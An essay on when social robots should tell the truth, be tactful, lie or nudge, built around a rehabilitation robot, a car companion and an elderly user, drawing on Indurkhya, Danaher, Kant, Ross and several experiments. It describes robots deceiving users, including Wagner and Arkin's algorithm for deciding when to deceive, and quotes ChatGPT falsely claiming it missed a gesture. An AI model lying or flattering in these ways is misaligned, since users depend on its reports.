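# When a social robot should tell the truth, be tactful, lie or nudge

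## Five ways a robot can answer an awkward question

A social robot interacts with people through speech, gesture or expression, usually as a coach, companion or carer. Some are simple, such as Paro, a furry robot seal that purrs and moves its flippers. It has served as a therapy aid for older people and people with dementia since the early 2000s. Others hold conversations, and sooner or later someone will ask them a question to which the true answer may hurt. Their designers have to decide whether the robot should then tell the truth, soften it, lie or do something else. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists disagree about that choice, and some doubt that a machine can lie at all.

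Suppose a man of eighty lives alone with a companion robot. One evening he asks it whether his daughter rang that day. The robot manages his phone, and the call log shows that she did not. The robot could answer in at least five ways.

| Kind of response | What the robot could say |
| --- | --- |
| No deception | "No, she did not ring today." |
| Outright deception | "Yes, while you were asleep. She sends her love." |
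| Tactful deception | "You were out in the garden for a long time this afternoon." |
| Nudging | "I have her number ready. I'll ring her now unless you'd rather not." |
| Self-deception | "I'm here, and I've been looking forward to our evening." |

The remark about the garden is true, but it encourages him to think that he missed a call. With the nudge, the call to the daughter goes ahead unless he objects. The last reply offers the robot itself as company, which works only if he is willing to treat a machine as able to look forward to an evening.

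The five-way division comes from *Ethical Aspects of Faking Emotions in Chatbots and Social Robots* (2023) by Bipin Indurkhya, a cognitive scientist at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. He begins by noting that people constantly lie and feign feelings with one another, sometimes to good effect, and that robots already feign feelings too. He then distinguishes three kinds of situation and illustrates each with a story. In the first, a vulnerable user needs support and the facts would discourage them, as when a patient relearning to walk says she never will. In the second, the user can do without the fact, as when an anxious driver asks his car companion what another motorist's obscene gesture meant. In the third, the news is grave and the user must have it, as with a cancer result, a dismissal or a partner's decision to leave.

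Indurkhya sees advantages and drawbacks in all five responses. Plain truth builds trust and is the easiest to program, but it does not always help the person. He calls outright deception "morally repugnant" but thinks it can help in some situations, such as terminal illness. Tactful deception is perhaps the most effective reply to the patient and to the woman awaiting her result, but it may also be the hardest to build, since the robot has to know the user's background and history. He regards nudging as a kind of manipulation, even when it is kindly meant. Self-deception can comfort people but can also become addictive. Because none of the five fits every context, he thinks a reasonable robot should be able to use any of them as the situation demands, perhaps telling the truth most of the time, and should learn how each user likes such moments handled.

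Indurkhya argues from invented stories, films and other people's studies, and did not test the replies on users. His five options also leave out truthful tact. His "no deception" reply is truthful but deliberately unemotional, so the honest robot in his cancer story announces a prognosis of three months without any feeling, and almost any deception looks humane by comparison. But the robot in the old man's flat could also say, "Not today. You had a long talk on Sunday, though. Shall we look at the photos she sent?" If the talk and the photos are real, this reply is entirely honest and much kinder than the bare no. The case for deceiving people looks weaker when replies like this are included.

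### Lies, tact and the line between them

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that someone believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. Whether a robot believes anything is disputed, so a workable definition for robots instead requires that the system's own data mark the statement as false. Deception is broader and covers any way of deliberately causing or sustaining a false belief in someone. A person can deceive by wearing a police uniform, packing a bag for a holiday they will not take, or keeping quiet. A white lie, told about a small matter for comfort or politeness, is still a lie. The garden remark is a palter, a true statement that misleads on purpose, and is not a lie because it is true.

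Tact means choosing what to say, and how, so as to spare someone's feelings. Nothing in that requires a falsehood. Tactful deception is narrower: it spares feelings by evasion, selective truth or a softened falsehood that leaves a false impression. A nudge is a change in the presentation of a choice that steers people without removing options or altering incentives much. The standard example is a new default, such as a rule that makes everyone an organ donor unless they tick a box. Self-deception, in the robot literature, is a user's willing treatment of a robot as if it had feelings. Indurkhya's model for it is Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s to which people grew attached even when they knew quite well what it was. (Philosophers normally mean something else by the word: holding a false belief because one wants it to be true.)

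The five responses do not form a single scale from honest to dishonest. Truth, lies and tactful deception all concern what the user ends up believing. A nudge concerns what he ends up doing, and the robot can combine it with any of those three. It can say truthfully that the daughter has not rung and then offer to dial, or it can lie that she wants him to ring back and then offer to dial. Self-deception is really the old man's response rather than the robot's, and designers can only make it easier or harder for him. If he sincerely came to believe that the machine had spent its day looking forward to the evening, he would no longer be playing along, and the robot would have deceived him.

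The line between tactful and outright deception is harder to draw, because Indurkhya's own examples cross it. In the driving story, the outright deception is to say that the other driver was waving hello, and the tactful one is to say that he was pointing to his sunroof. The robot knows that he did neither, so the tactful reply is also a lie, though a more inventive one. In the cancer story, the tactful robot says that it will check for the report later, although it already has the report. Only the rehabilitation robot's tactful reply, that the patient's posture is 5% better than yesterday, could be true, and Indurkhya notes that the robot would first have to be able to assess her posture.

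Two questions sort these replies better than the label "tactful" does: does the robot assert anything that its own data contradict, and would the user feel misled on learning what the robot knew? A reply that contradicts the data is a lie, however gentle the tone. If the reply doesn't contradict the data but the user would still feel misled, the robot has deceived without lying. The garden remark is an example, and so, arguably, is the promise to check later, which says nothing false about the report but lets the woman think it has not come. A reply that raises neither problem is tactful.

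The test compares the robot's statement with its data rather than with the facts, because a robot that accurately repeats a faulty call log is mistaken but not lying. A robot with no data either way is a harder case. Bridewell and Isaac illustrate it in *Reasoning About Deceit* with a car salesman who praises a car's wheels. He is lying if he thinks they are bad, paltering if they are fine and he wants to distract the buyer from the engine, and bullshitting if he has no idea. A companion robot that says "I'm sure she was thinking of you" is like the salesman who has no idea. Nothing in its data contradicts the sentence, so it passes the test for assertions, but a user who learned that the robot had no evidence for it might well feel misled.

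A falsehood need not deceive anyone if both sides understand it as a convention. When a servant tells a visitor that "Madam is not at home", and both understand this to mean that she would rather not see anyone, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count it as a lie, because the servant does not intend the visitor to believe the words. Someone who knows and accepts that his robot praises all cooking is in much the same position as the visitor. This excuse holds only if he really knows it, so it does not apply to a user who cannot understand the convention.

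### What robots deceive about, and who does the deceiving

A robot can also mislead people about itself. In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher separates three kinds of robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. His example is a diagnostic robot that misrepresents your health to tempt you into treatment you do not need. Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or feeling that the robot lacks. A companion robot that says it is looking forward to the evening may be an example. Hidden state deception conceals something that the robot does have. For instance, a robot might turn its eyes away from you while a concealed camera keeps recording.

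Danaher thinks that external state deception should be judged by the same rules for robots as for people, and that the hidden kind is the worst of the three, a form of betrayal. He thinks the superficial kind is not deception in most cases. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings, so a robot whose caring behaviour is consistent and complete gives its user as much reason to believe it cares as a person would. He is responding to Sherry Turkle, who holds that simulated feeling is never feeling.

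Laypeople seem to agree with Danaher about hidden states but not about superficial ones. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 participants one of three short stories. Participants rated a housekeeping robot that secretly filmed a holiday guest as the most deceptive and approved of it least. They rated a shop robot that complained it would be sore from carrying a couch, though it could feel nothing, about as deceptive as a robot that told a comforting falsehood about the world. They generally approved of the comforting falsehood and disapproved of the complaint. Because the study used only one story for each kind of deception, the ratings may reflect the details of the stories as much as Danaher's categories.

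All these descriptions treat the robot as the one that lies, conceals or misleads. Henrik Skaug Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, thinks this gets responsibility wrong. On his account, a robot cannot own its actions, so strictly speaking it cannot deceive. It is an instrument, like a costume that a designer wears to a masquerade, and the people who make or deploy it answer for what it says. They cannot excuse themselves by saying the machine was unpredictable, because they designed it to be so. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi take the same position in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of sixteen studies.

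Most people who read about a robot telling a falsehood say that it lied. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, ran an online experiment in the United States with a story about a hotel receptionist called Ken, described to some participants as an experienced employee and to others as an advanced robot. When a guest asks to see the manager, Ken says that she is not in the hotel, although he thinks that she is in her office and does not want visitors. Kneer analysed the answers of 333 people. When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot, and participants blamed the two to the same degree. In another version, the manager had left without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true by accident. Most people still called it a lie (75% for the human, 64% for the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant). This gives some support for judging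 a robot's reply by the information it had rather than by whether the reply turns out to be true.

The experiment used a single written story, and Kneer deliberately chose a lie that doesn't benefit the hearer, so it doesn't show how people judge a robot that lies out of kindness. The results are compatible with Sætra's claim, which is about who is in fact responsible, because Kneer measured only which statements people call lies and whom they blame. A robot's statement can fairly be called a lie while the people behind the machine remain responsible for it. Kneer himself worries that those people may receive too little blame if the public blames the robot. That may depend on the case, because when Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, participants who had read about the secret filming often named someone.

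Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, go further and argue that deception need not be intentional. They start from the person with the false belief, who may have formed it from the robot's looks and manner without anyone planning it. This stretches "deception" beyond its usual meaning, but a company that learns of such a belief and leaves the design alone is then sustaining it on purpose.

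### When honesty may give way

Whether a kind lie is ever right depends on how much weight honesty carries. Immanuel Kant gave it absolute weight in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He argued that if a murderer asks whether your friend is hiding in your house, and you cannot avoid answering, you must not lie. In his view, even a lie that hurts nobody in particular wrongs mankind in general, because it weakens trust in all declarations and in the contracts that rest on them. He also held the liar responsible for whatever follows. Suppose you say your friend has gone out, not knowing that he really has. If the murderer then meets him in the street and kills him, Kant would hold you partly responsible for the death.

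Few people defend Kant's argument in his 1797 essay. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) calls it "woefully inadequate philosophically" and treats the essay as philosophy of law, not ethics. But the strict view does not depend on this essay alone. Jens Timmermann finds the duty not to lie throughout Kant's work, as Kant's prime example of a strict obligation. The view is also less strict about conversation than it sounds, because the essay concerns statements that one cannot avoid making. A care robot that says it would rather leave a test result to the doctor has made no false statement, so even a Kantian designer has some room for tact.

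The British philosopher W. D. Ross replaced one absolute rule with several duties. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) lists seven: fidelity to promises, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. Each duty always has some weight but can be outweighed by others. Ross derived the duty not to lie from two of them, since a lie normally harms the hearer and also breaks the implicit promise in ordinary talk to say what one really thinks. Ross's *What Makes Right Actions Right* argues that the duty to relieve someone's distress can outweigh a promise. By the same reasoning, comfort could outweigh honesty in the old man's flat. But Ross adds that if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal amounts of good, he would keep the promise, so a lie that does only as much good as the truth is still wrong.

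For someone who judges by consequences alone, a lie is no worse than the truth if its overall effects are as good. Sharkey and Sharkey come close to this view when they propose that deception in social robotics is wrong where it has harmful effects on individuals and society. These effects are hard to weigh because a lie comforts immediately, while the harm comes later and elsewhere. Sætra gives the example of a partner who always says that your outfit looks good. You may still trust your partner in general, but you can no longer rely on their opinion of your outfits. The experiments do not give a general answer either. In the studies that Esposito and colleagues reviewed, deception by robots eroded trust under some conditions and improved engagement or performance under others.

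Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, argue that robots need the ability to deceive. They describe ordinary speech as governed by standing norms, such as being truthful, polite, brief and relevant. A machine could represent these norms as a ranked set of goals and look for the sentence that satisfies as many of them as possible. Bridewell and Isaac define deception as speech in which some further goal ranks above the standing norms. The salesman's further goal is to sell the car, but such a goal can also be a good one. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Isaac said that a robot faced with the murderer's question can at best stay silent if it cannot lie, but if it can, it may send the murderer the wrong way and save a life. He made a similar case for small compliments, because praising a colleague's haircut tells them that they belong, whether or not the speaker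 likes the haircut.

The example of the murderer is a good argument for giving a robot the ability to deceive, but it does little to justify most of the likely uses of that ability. In that example, the robot deceives a wrongdoer to protect somebody else. In the old man's flat, it would deceive the person it serves for his own good, which needs a separate defence. The compliments raise a different problem, because a robot that habitually tells users what pleases them rather than what is accurate is sycophantic.

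Disputes about particular replies often involve four considerations: welfare, autonomy, paternalism and trust. Welfare is whether the reply leaves the person better off, both that evening and over the following months. Autonomy is a person's ability to run their own life by their own values and on true information. An old man who wrongly believes that his daughter rang has lost a reason to ring her. Paternalism is overriding or bypassing a person's choice for their own good, and a kind lie does this if the person would have wanted to know the truth. Trust matters because a robot that invents a phone call tonight may need the man to believe it tomorrow, when it tells him he has not yet taken his pills.

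The remaining consideration is whose interest the reply serves. Danaher calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote. A robot's words also come from people its user doesn't see. Indurkhya gives the example of a care robot that nudges its user to see a doctor. The robot has to suggest a provider, two or three may be equally good, and the app's makers may gain if it favours one of them. Offering the old man an evening with the robot in place of his daughter's call may comfort him, but it also keeps him talking to a product whose maker may profit from the time he spends with it.

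## A rehabilitation robot and a discouraged patient

Jane broke her leg skiing and spent four weeks in a cast. She is now relearning to walk at a rehabilitation centre, where a robot called Casper helps her practise. One day she feels unwell and says she is doing terribly and will never walk normally again. Casper's measurements show that she is 10% slower than the day before. This is the first of the three stories by Indurkhya, who groups Jane with people who are depressed or suicidal.

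His truthful Casper replies, "Yes, Jane, you are walking 10% slower than yesterday." The figure is accurate, but the "Yes" is unjustified. Jane has predicted how the rest of her life will go, and Casper agrees, offering one day's change in speed as evidence. This truthful reply may well leave her believing that the measurements confirm her fear, when they do not, and she may give up exercises she needs. Comparisons with an earlier day or week are easy to misread even without the "Yes". Indurkhya's phone showed him that he had walked 10% less than the week before, when his average had only slipped from 15 kilometres to 13.5.

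The lying Casper says, "No, you are doing great today!" Indurkhya adds that an invented number, such as a gait 5% faster than yesterday, would make the lie more convincing. The case for the lie is that Jane would believe her pace is improving and might keep practising. But she would also act on the number. She might walk further than her leg can bear, or tell her physiotherapist that she is getting faster. If she has slowed down because the leg is swollen or healing badly, the physiotherapist would miss a warning sign and Jane may turn down a check-up she needs.

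In the tactful version, Casper says, "You are doing great! Your posture is 5% better than yesterday." If Casper has measured her posture, the remark about it is true, and Jane can safely act on it by continuing to stand straight. But nothing in Casper's data supports "You are doing great!", and Jane will probably think it refers to her walking, since that is what she was complaining about, so it would be better to leave it out.

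Indurkhya also put the story to ChatGPT in 2023. In the reply it drafted, Casper acknowledges Jane's frustration, tells her that healing takes time and that setbacks are normal, and promises to support her. ChatGPT also proposed a rest. This addresses Jane's fear by giving her a reason to think that she can have a bad day and still recover fully. Yet the reply also assures her that she has "already made great strides" and will keep making progress. Nothing in the story supports the claim about her strides. Casper may have a log that does, but if it makes the claim without checking, it is like the car salesman who praises the wheels without knowing anything about them.

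### A formula for polite speech

Psychologists have turned this kind of choice into a formula. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, assume that a speaker has three aims: to inform the listener, to please her, and to come across as someone who cares about informing or pleasing, or both. Each possible remark *w* gets a score, its utility, given the true state of affairs *s*:

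U_total = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pres · U_pres − C

The terms work as follows.

- **U_inf** is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the truth after hearing the remark. It is zero if she becomes certain of the truth and more and more negative the further she is from it.
- **U_soc** is the average value, to the listener, of the states she now thinks possible. It rises with how good the news sounds, whether or not the news is true.
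- **U_pres** is the logarithm of the probability that she gives to the speaker having a certain mix of honesty and kindness, namely the mix that the speaker wants to project. Yoon and colleagues write this mix as φ, which runs from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative).
- **C** is the cost of the remark, which grows with the number of words.

The three weights add up to 1 and represent how much the speaker cares about informing (ω_inf), pleasing (ω_soc) and making the right impression (ω_pres). The speaker chooses each remark with probability proportional to exp(α · U_total), so a larger α means that it chooses the remark with the highest score more reliably.

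The listener's beliefs come from several layers of reasoning. The first layer is an imaginary listener who takes words literally. The second is a simple speaker who chooses words for that listener, balancing information against kindness. The third is a shrewder listener who hears "amazing" and considers both how good the performance was and whether the speaker was just being nice. The polite speaker chooses words for this shrewder listener.

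A small example shows how the weights matter for Jane. Suppose her walk today could have been poor, fair or good, worth 0, 1 and 2 to her, and that it was poor. Casper wants to seem both honest and kind, and chooses among three remarks. The percentages below are invented for illustration, but the full model would calculate them.

| Remark | Jane's belief: poor / fair / good | Jane thinks Casper is both honest and kind | U_inf | U_soc | U_pres | C |
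| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You walked badly." | 90% / 10% / 0% | 20% | −0.11 | 0.1 | −1.61 | 0 |
| "That wasn't terrible." | 40% / 40% / 20% | 60% | −0.92 | 0.8 | −0.51 | 0.1 |
| "You walked brilliantly." | 10% / 20% / 70% | 20% | −2.30 | 1.6 | −1.61 | 0 |

With weights of 0.35 on informing, 0.10 on pleasing and 0.55 on the impression made, the indirect remark scores 0.35 × (−0.92) + 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.55 × (−0.51) − 0.1, or about −0.62. The same calculation for the other remarks and for two other sets of weights gives these totals:

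| Weights: inform / please / impress | "You walked badly." | "That wasn't terrible." | "You walked brilliantly." | Best remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 | −0.24 | −0.80 | −1.84 | Blunt truth |
| 0.35 / 0.10 / 0.55 | −0.91 | −0.62 | −1.53 | Indirect remark |
| 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.40 | 0.89 | False compliment |

Jane's walk and her likely reactions are the same in every row. Only Casper's priorities differ, and someone has to set them.

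To see whether people talk like this, Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people online in the United States. The participants read short scenes, such as one where Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Each scene gave Ann's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, and her goal: to be informative, to be kind, or both. Every participant saw all twelve combinations and chose what Ann would most likely say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When Ann thought the poem was bad and wanted to be both kind and informative, people chose negated remarks, such as "It wasn't terrible", more often than when she had only one of these goals.

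The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in the choices, and a version without the pleasing term accounted for 96%, so this measure barely separates the two. But in a comparison that penalises needless flexibility, the full model explained the data at least 50,000 times better than any simpler version. It was also the only one to reproduce the strong preference for negated remarks about the worst performances. For a speaker with both goals, the best-fitting weights were 0.36 on informing, 0.11 on pleasing and 0.54 on the impression made. The weight on the impression made was the largest in every condition, even though nobody had told the participants that Ann cared how she came across. On this account, much of what sounds like consideration for the listener is the speaker protecting her own image, which is a poor reason for a rehabilitation robot to be vague.

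Language models show some of the same habits. Zhao's University of Washington thesis, *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, tested people and language models on the same English scenarios, some with a fixed set of replies and some open-ended. Models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key effects from earlier research on politeness. If Casper runs on such a model, it may therefore manage a tactful tone without hand-written rules. It may also prefer vague remarks to clear ones, as people do, and training can make these models even more prone to flattery.

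The formula includes how good the news sounds to Jane when she hears it but leaves out what she does afterwards. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a version that included later consequences might explain why informing people is so often kind. In the example, the false compliment scores 0.49 higher than the indirect remark when pleasing has a weight of 0.8. If the compliment led Jane to overexert herself, and the expected harm came to just over 0.6 on her scale, the indirect remark would score higher. That amount of harm is less than a third of the difference between a poor walk and a good one.

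The other gap is that every permitted remark rates the same thing on the same scale, so participants could not have Ann praise one good metaphor. "It wasn't terrible" is literally false if the poem was terrible, so the politest remark in the experiment can be a softened falsehood. A true remark about Jane's posture differs because it changes the subject to something that did go well.

### What false encouragement does

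Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, tried false encouragement on 34 adults aged 58 to 95, with an average age of about 69. The participants sorted pills into weekly organisers while a recorded voice read out strings of letters and stopped without warning to ask for the third letter from the end. After each answer, a small humanoid robot made a happy or a disappointed gesture. For half of the participants, the gestures were always accurate. For the other half, once they had made more than two mistakes, the robot made the happy gesture after wrong answers too. Each participant also did the tasks without the robot, with a screen that turned green or red instead.

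The false gestures did not improve performance. People who received them answered an average of 5.33 questions correctly, compared with 6.6 for those who received accurate feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. The deceived group gave lower ratings on all six questions about workload, significantly so for frustration (p = 0.044), time pressure (p = 0.009) and effort (p = 0.006).

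Shim and Arkin conclude that the deception reduced frustration and increased engagement. The first conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they tested six ratings on a small sample and the frustration result only just reached significance. The second is harder to accept because, when asked how hard they had worked to reach their level of performance, the deceived group reported working less hard. They may have been so absorbed that the work felt easy, as Shim and Arkin suggest, or they may have relaxed because the robot seemed satisfied. A patient like Jane has to work at her exercises to recover, so a robot would not help her if it made her feel better by getting her to try less.

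The robot's physical presence may strengthen the effect of its feedback. Participants rated its feedback as more helpful and more trustworthy than the screen's, and one described "a sense of wanting to please the robot". They were undecided about the ethics of deception. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average rating was 3.24 for the statement that a robot may hide or misrepresent information if this helps people, and 3.0 for the statement that it should always be honest. Participants were slightly more accepting of deception when the questions included a setting, such as medicine or education, and the condition that the deception was strictly for people's benefit.

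People have firmer opinions when the risk is described more concretely. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues ran three online surveys in 2023, with about 80 usable responses each. They asked whether an instructor should give false encouragement to a 70-year-old man who is learning to sort his pills. When the instructor was human, 76% of the answers were against it, compared with 86% for a robot described in text and 77% for a robot shown in a video. The most common reason was that a mistake with pills can kill. Some respondents to the video survey also said the man would never learn the task if the instructor lied to him. People objected much less to a robot sometimes letting an older opponent win a board game, which was acceptable in 60% of the answers to the text survey.

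Jane's case falls between the two. A kind word about her walking could lead to a fall or a badly healed bone, which is worse than an unearned win at a board game, but it is unlikely to kill her. Designers can't simply leave such cases to a language model. *What Should a Robot Do?* (Rogers, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements about robot deception with those of language models, and found that the two agreed when the risk was high but often diverged when it was low.

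### Showing patients less than they have done

Rehabilitation researchers have also tested the opposite falsehood, in which the patient appears to be doing worse than they are. The patient pushes against a robotic device while a screen shows how hard they are pushing. The software alters the scale so that reaching the same mark takes more force. If the change is small enough, the patient doesn't notice it. In *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2004), this method got older people to increase their force by 72.5% and one person with a motor impairment to increase it by 97.7%.

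The method works because people judge their own effort largely by what they see. Brewer, Fagan and colleagues (2005), in *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion*, found that the displayed force accounted for 99% of the variation in a participant's ratings of effort, even when the display was false. They also found that a person with a motor impairment could not detect a discrepancy until it reached about 46% for force and 45% for distance.

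Some evidence suggests that this can help patients. *Visual Feedback Manipulation for Hand Rehabilitation in a Robotic Environment* (Brewer, 2006) describes three people with long-standing effects of stroke or brain injury who followed the altered display beyond the levels predicted by their initial assessments. All three gained function, but three patients are too few to show how much of the gain came from the distortion and how much from practice. *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* (Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky, 2007) tested a related idea on 51 healthy young adults, who had to move a thumb and finger in a set pattern. Enlarging the displayed errors by 20% shifted people's improvement from one finger to the other but did not speed up learning overall.

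These experiments show that a false display can get people to work harder than they realize, but not that deception helps patients in general. False praise could instead persuade Jane that she has done enough. People who can't tell that they are pushing almost twice as hard will also have trouble noticing when to stop, so a therapist has to set the limits. Much of the objection to the deception would disappear if a patient agreed beforehand to exercises in which the display may be off by an undisclosed amount. Jane has not agreed to anything like this when she cries out to Casper.

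False figures look less useful over a longer period. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, gave 162 adults an Apple Watch for five weeks. After a first week without a step count, the watch showed some of them their true count, some a count 40% too high and some a count 40% too low. A fourth group saw the true count and took a short online course on how beliefs about one's own activity can affect health and how to adopt more positive ones.

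The inflated count had almost no effect beyond that of the true count. People with the deflated count felt worse, ate less healthily and had lower self-esteem, and their blood pressure and heart rate rose compared with the accurate group. No group walked more. People who took the course had better mood and everyday functioning than those who saw only the true count. Zahrt and colleagues call their results preliminary because they measured many outcomes and did not adjust for this. The participants were also not patients. Still, in the closest comparison available, an honest figure with a helpful explanation did better than a flattering lie.

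More data will not necessarily help Jane either. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Self-Monitoring Approach Using Fitness Trackers to Improve Walking Ability* covers a trial with 151 stroke inpatients. One group received feedback on their walking speed, and the other received the same feedback plus records of their daily walking from wireless sensors. The two groups walked equally well at the end. Casper therefore has no duty to recite every measurement and can choose those that Jane can use.

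Experiments on robot coaches provide more evidence about the coach's manner than about false praise. Esposito and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Katie Winkle and colleagues in which people did more voluntary repetitions of an exercise with a robot that talked in a human-like way than with a socially neutral one. The human-like robots claimed to be excited about the session or to share the user's tastes in exercise, so the experiment does not separate the effect of friendliness from that of pretence. It also doesn't show that a coach has to misreport someone's results to motivate them.

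### How far a true compliment can go

To be tactful, a robot must find something true and good to say. This depends partly on its sensors, but a robot with many sensors can find improvements that are only chance. Suppose that Casper tracks ten independent features of Jane's walk, and that each is equally likely to be better or worse than the day before through chance alone. At least one of them will then be better on 1,023 days out of 1,024. Casper could nearly always give Jane a true compliment, but she would learn nothing about her recovery from it. If she later found out how Casper chose its compliments, she would have reason to feel misled, and people who discover that a robot has deceived them usually trust it less.

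Under a stricter rule, Casper would mention an improvement only if it exceeds normal day-to-day variation or has lasted about a week. On days when nothing qualifies, Casper can say that Jane finished her exercises despite feeling awful, if she did. It can also say that one slow session cannot show whether she will walk normally. This is true on any day and answers what she said more directly than a remark about posture.

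An indirect answer also hides less than it seems to. Yoon and colleagues point out that a shrewd listener who hears "not terrible" strongly suspects the speaker is being kind, and so learns more about the bad performance than the literal words convey. Jane can reason the same way. If Casper usually reports her speed but today talks only about her posture, she will guess why, and may imagine something worse than 10%.

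If Jane asks outright whether she was slower than yesterday, the remark about posture becomes an evasion. She has asked for a fact about her own body that Casper has, and she may need it to decide whether to rest, carry on or see someone about the leg. Casper can still choose what to say alongside the number: "Yes, about 10%. That's only one day, and we can't tell from it how you'll walk when you've recovered. Does the leg hurt more than it did yesterday?" If it does, Casper should stop the session and call the physiotherapist. If Jane asks whether she will ever walk normally, Casper should say that it has no measurement that can answer that, and offer to put the question to someone who has examined the leg.

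## A car companion and another driver's rude gesture

Jack is an anxious driver, and a companion robot called Gabby rides with him and talks to keep him relaxed. On a road trip, another driver gestures at him and speeds off. Jack asks, "What was that guy trying to say?" Gabby has seen that the gesture was obscene.

Indurkhya uses this story as an example of situations in which the user doesn't need the truth. Jane needed to know her walking speed to decide whether to rest, but Jack has no obvious need to know about the insult. The other driver has gone, and Jack will probably never meet him again. The truth would upset Jack a little and might make him drive worse. If a robot's white lie is ever harmless, it should be harmless here. Indurkhya thinks robots should generally avoid outright deception, but he accepts that it may be justified in this case. He also points out that ignoring the question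 could leave Jack anxious about what the gesture meant.

In Indurkhya's truthful version, Gabby says that the man gave Jack the finger. In the other two versions, Gabby lies, saying in one that the man was waving hello and in the other that he was pointing to his sunroof. The wave is hard to believe because Jack saw the man gesture and race away. The sunroof lie is more plausible and therefore riskier, because an anxious driver may wonder whether something is wrong with his own roof and look up to check while the car is moving.

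When Indurkhya gave ChatGPT the story in 2023, it proposed that Gabby say it "didn't quite catch" what the other driver was trying to communicate, remind Jack that people are sometimes rude on the road, and perhaps suggest deep breaths. Gabby did catch the gesture, so the reply is still a lie. It sounds more honest than the wave because the lie is about Gabby's own perception, not the other driver.

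A lie about what Gabby saw could matter more to Jack than a lie about a stranger. If he believes the reply, he will think Gabby missed a gesture that he noticed himself, and he may start to discount its warnings about cyclists. If he realizes the reply is false, he learns that Gabby sometimes pretends not to have seen things. In Danaher's terms, this is arguably hidden state deception, though a kindly fib is much milder than a secret camera. But Jack can't check what Gabby has seen, so he depends on its reports.

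### Truthful replies and where they fail

Gabby could say, "Nothing you need to act on. He's gone." This is true if Gabby has checked the car and the other driver has left. It answers the practical part of Jack's question, which may be all he wanted. If Jack later learned what the gesture was, he would probably not feel misled, because Gabby had told him only that he could ignore it.

The reply fails if Jack asks again. "But what was it?" is a direct question about something that happened to him, and a second evasion would probably worry him more than the answer. Jack will also soon learn what the phrase means if Gabby uses it only for insults. Sometimes the insult does call for action. If Jack had just drifted across a lane or left his headlights on full beam, the other driver's anger is information about Jack's driving. If the man is still just ahead and braking hard, Jack should keep his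 distance.

Gabby could avoid most of these problems by saying slightly more: "He was being rude. He's gone now, and the car is fine." This tells Jack what kind of gesture it was without describing it. It would still hurt someone who takes any hostility from strangers badly. Gabby would be wrong to add that Jack had done nothing to provoke the gesture without knowing that. Gabby could also offer to explain at the next stop, but many anxious people would then spend the drive imagining something worse than a raised finger.

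All these replies assume that Gabby has read the gesture correctly. In Indurkhya's story it has, but a real car's system would have about a second to interpret a moving hand behind glass. Drivers also gesture to point out a flat tyre, an open boot or a bag left on the roof. Suppose that out of 1,000 gestures, 900 are insults and 100 are warnings, and that Gabby recognises 95% of the insults but mistakes 5% of the warnings for insults. It will then class 860 gestures as insults, 5 of which are warnings. The error rate is low, but if Gabby describes every apparent insult as a friendly wave, it will tell five drivers that a stranger was greeting them when he was trying to warn them.

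Admitting the uncertainty would let those drivers correct the mistake. If Gabby says, "It looked rude to me, but I'm checking the tyres and doors," a driver who saw the man point at a back wheel can say so, whereas the lie removes that check. For the white lie to be harmless, Gabby has to be confident that the gesture was an insult and that it wasn't prompted by something the driver would benefit from knowing.

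### Calculating whether to lie

Some roboticists want a robot to work out for itself when a lie is worth telling. In *Lies and Deception*, Wagner proposes a method based on interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that represents a social situation as a table of rewards and costs. Wagner and Arkin (2016) had already used the theory in *Acting Deceptively*, which presented an algorithm that a robot uses to decide whether a situation warrants deception. In one demonstration, a robot playing hide-and-seek learned to leave a false trail.

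In Wagner's scheme, each possible action has an outcome for the robot and one for its partner. A white lie makes no difference to the liar and benefits the hearer. In Wagner's numbers, Gabby gets 0 whatever it says, while Jack gets −10 from the truth and +10 from the lie. Wagner says the numbers are arbitrary except for their differences. The robot then transforms them according to its disposition, its settled tendency to favour itself, its partner or both. The table applies four of Wagner's dispositions to Gabby.

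| Disposition | What the robot maximises | Score for truth | Score for lie | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egoistic | Its own outcome | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Altruistic | Jack's outcome | −10 | 10 | Lie |
| Cooperative | The sum of both outcomes | −10 | 10 | Lie |
| Competitive | Its own outcome minus Jack's | 10 | −10 | Truth |

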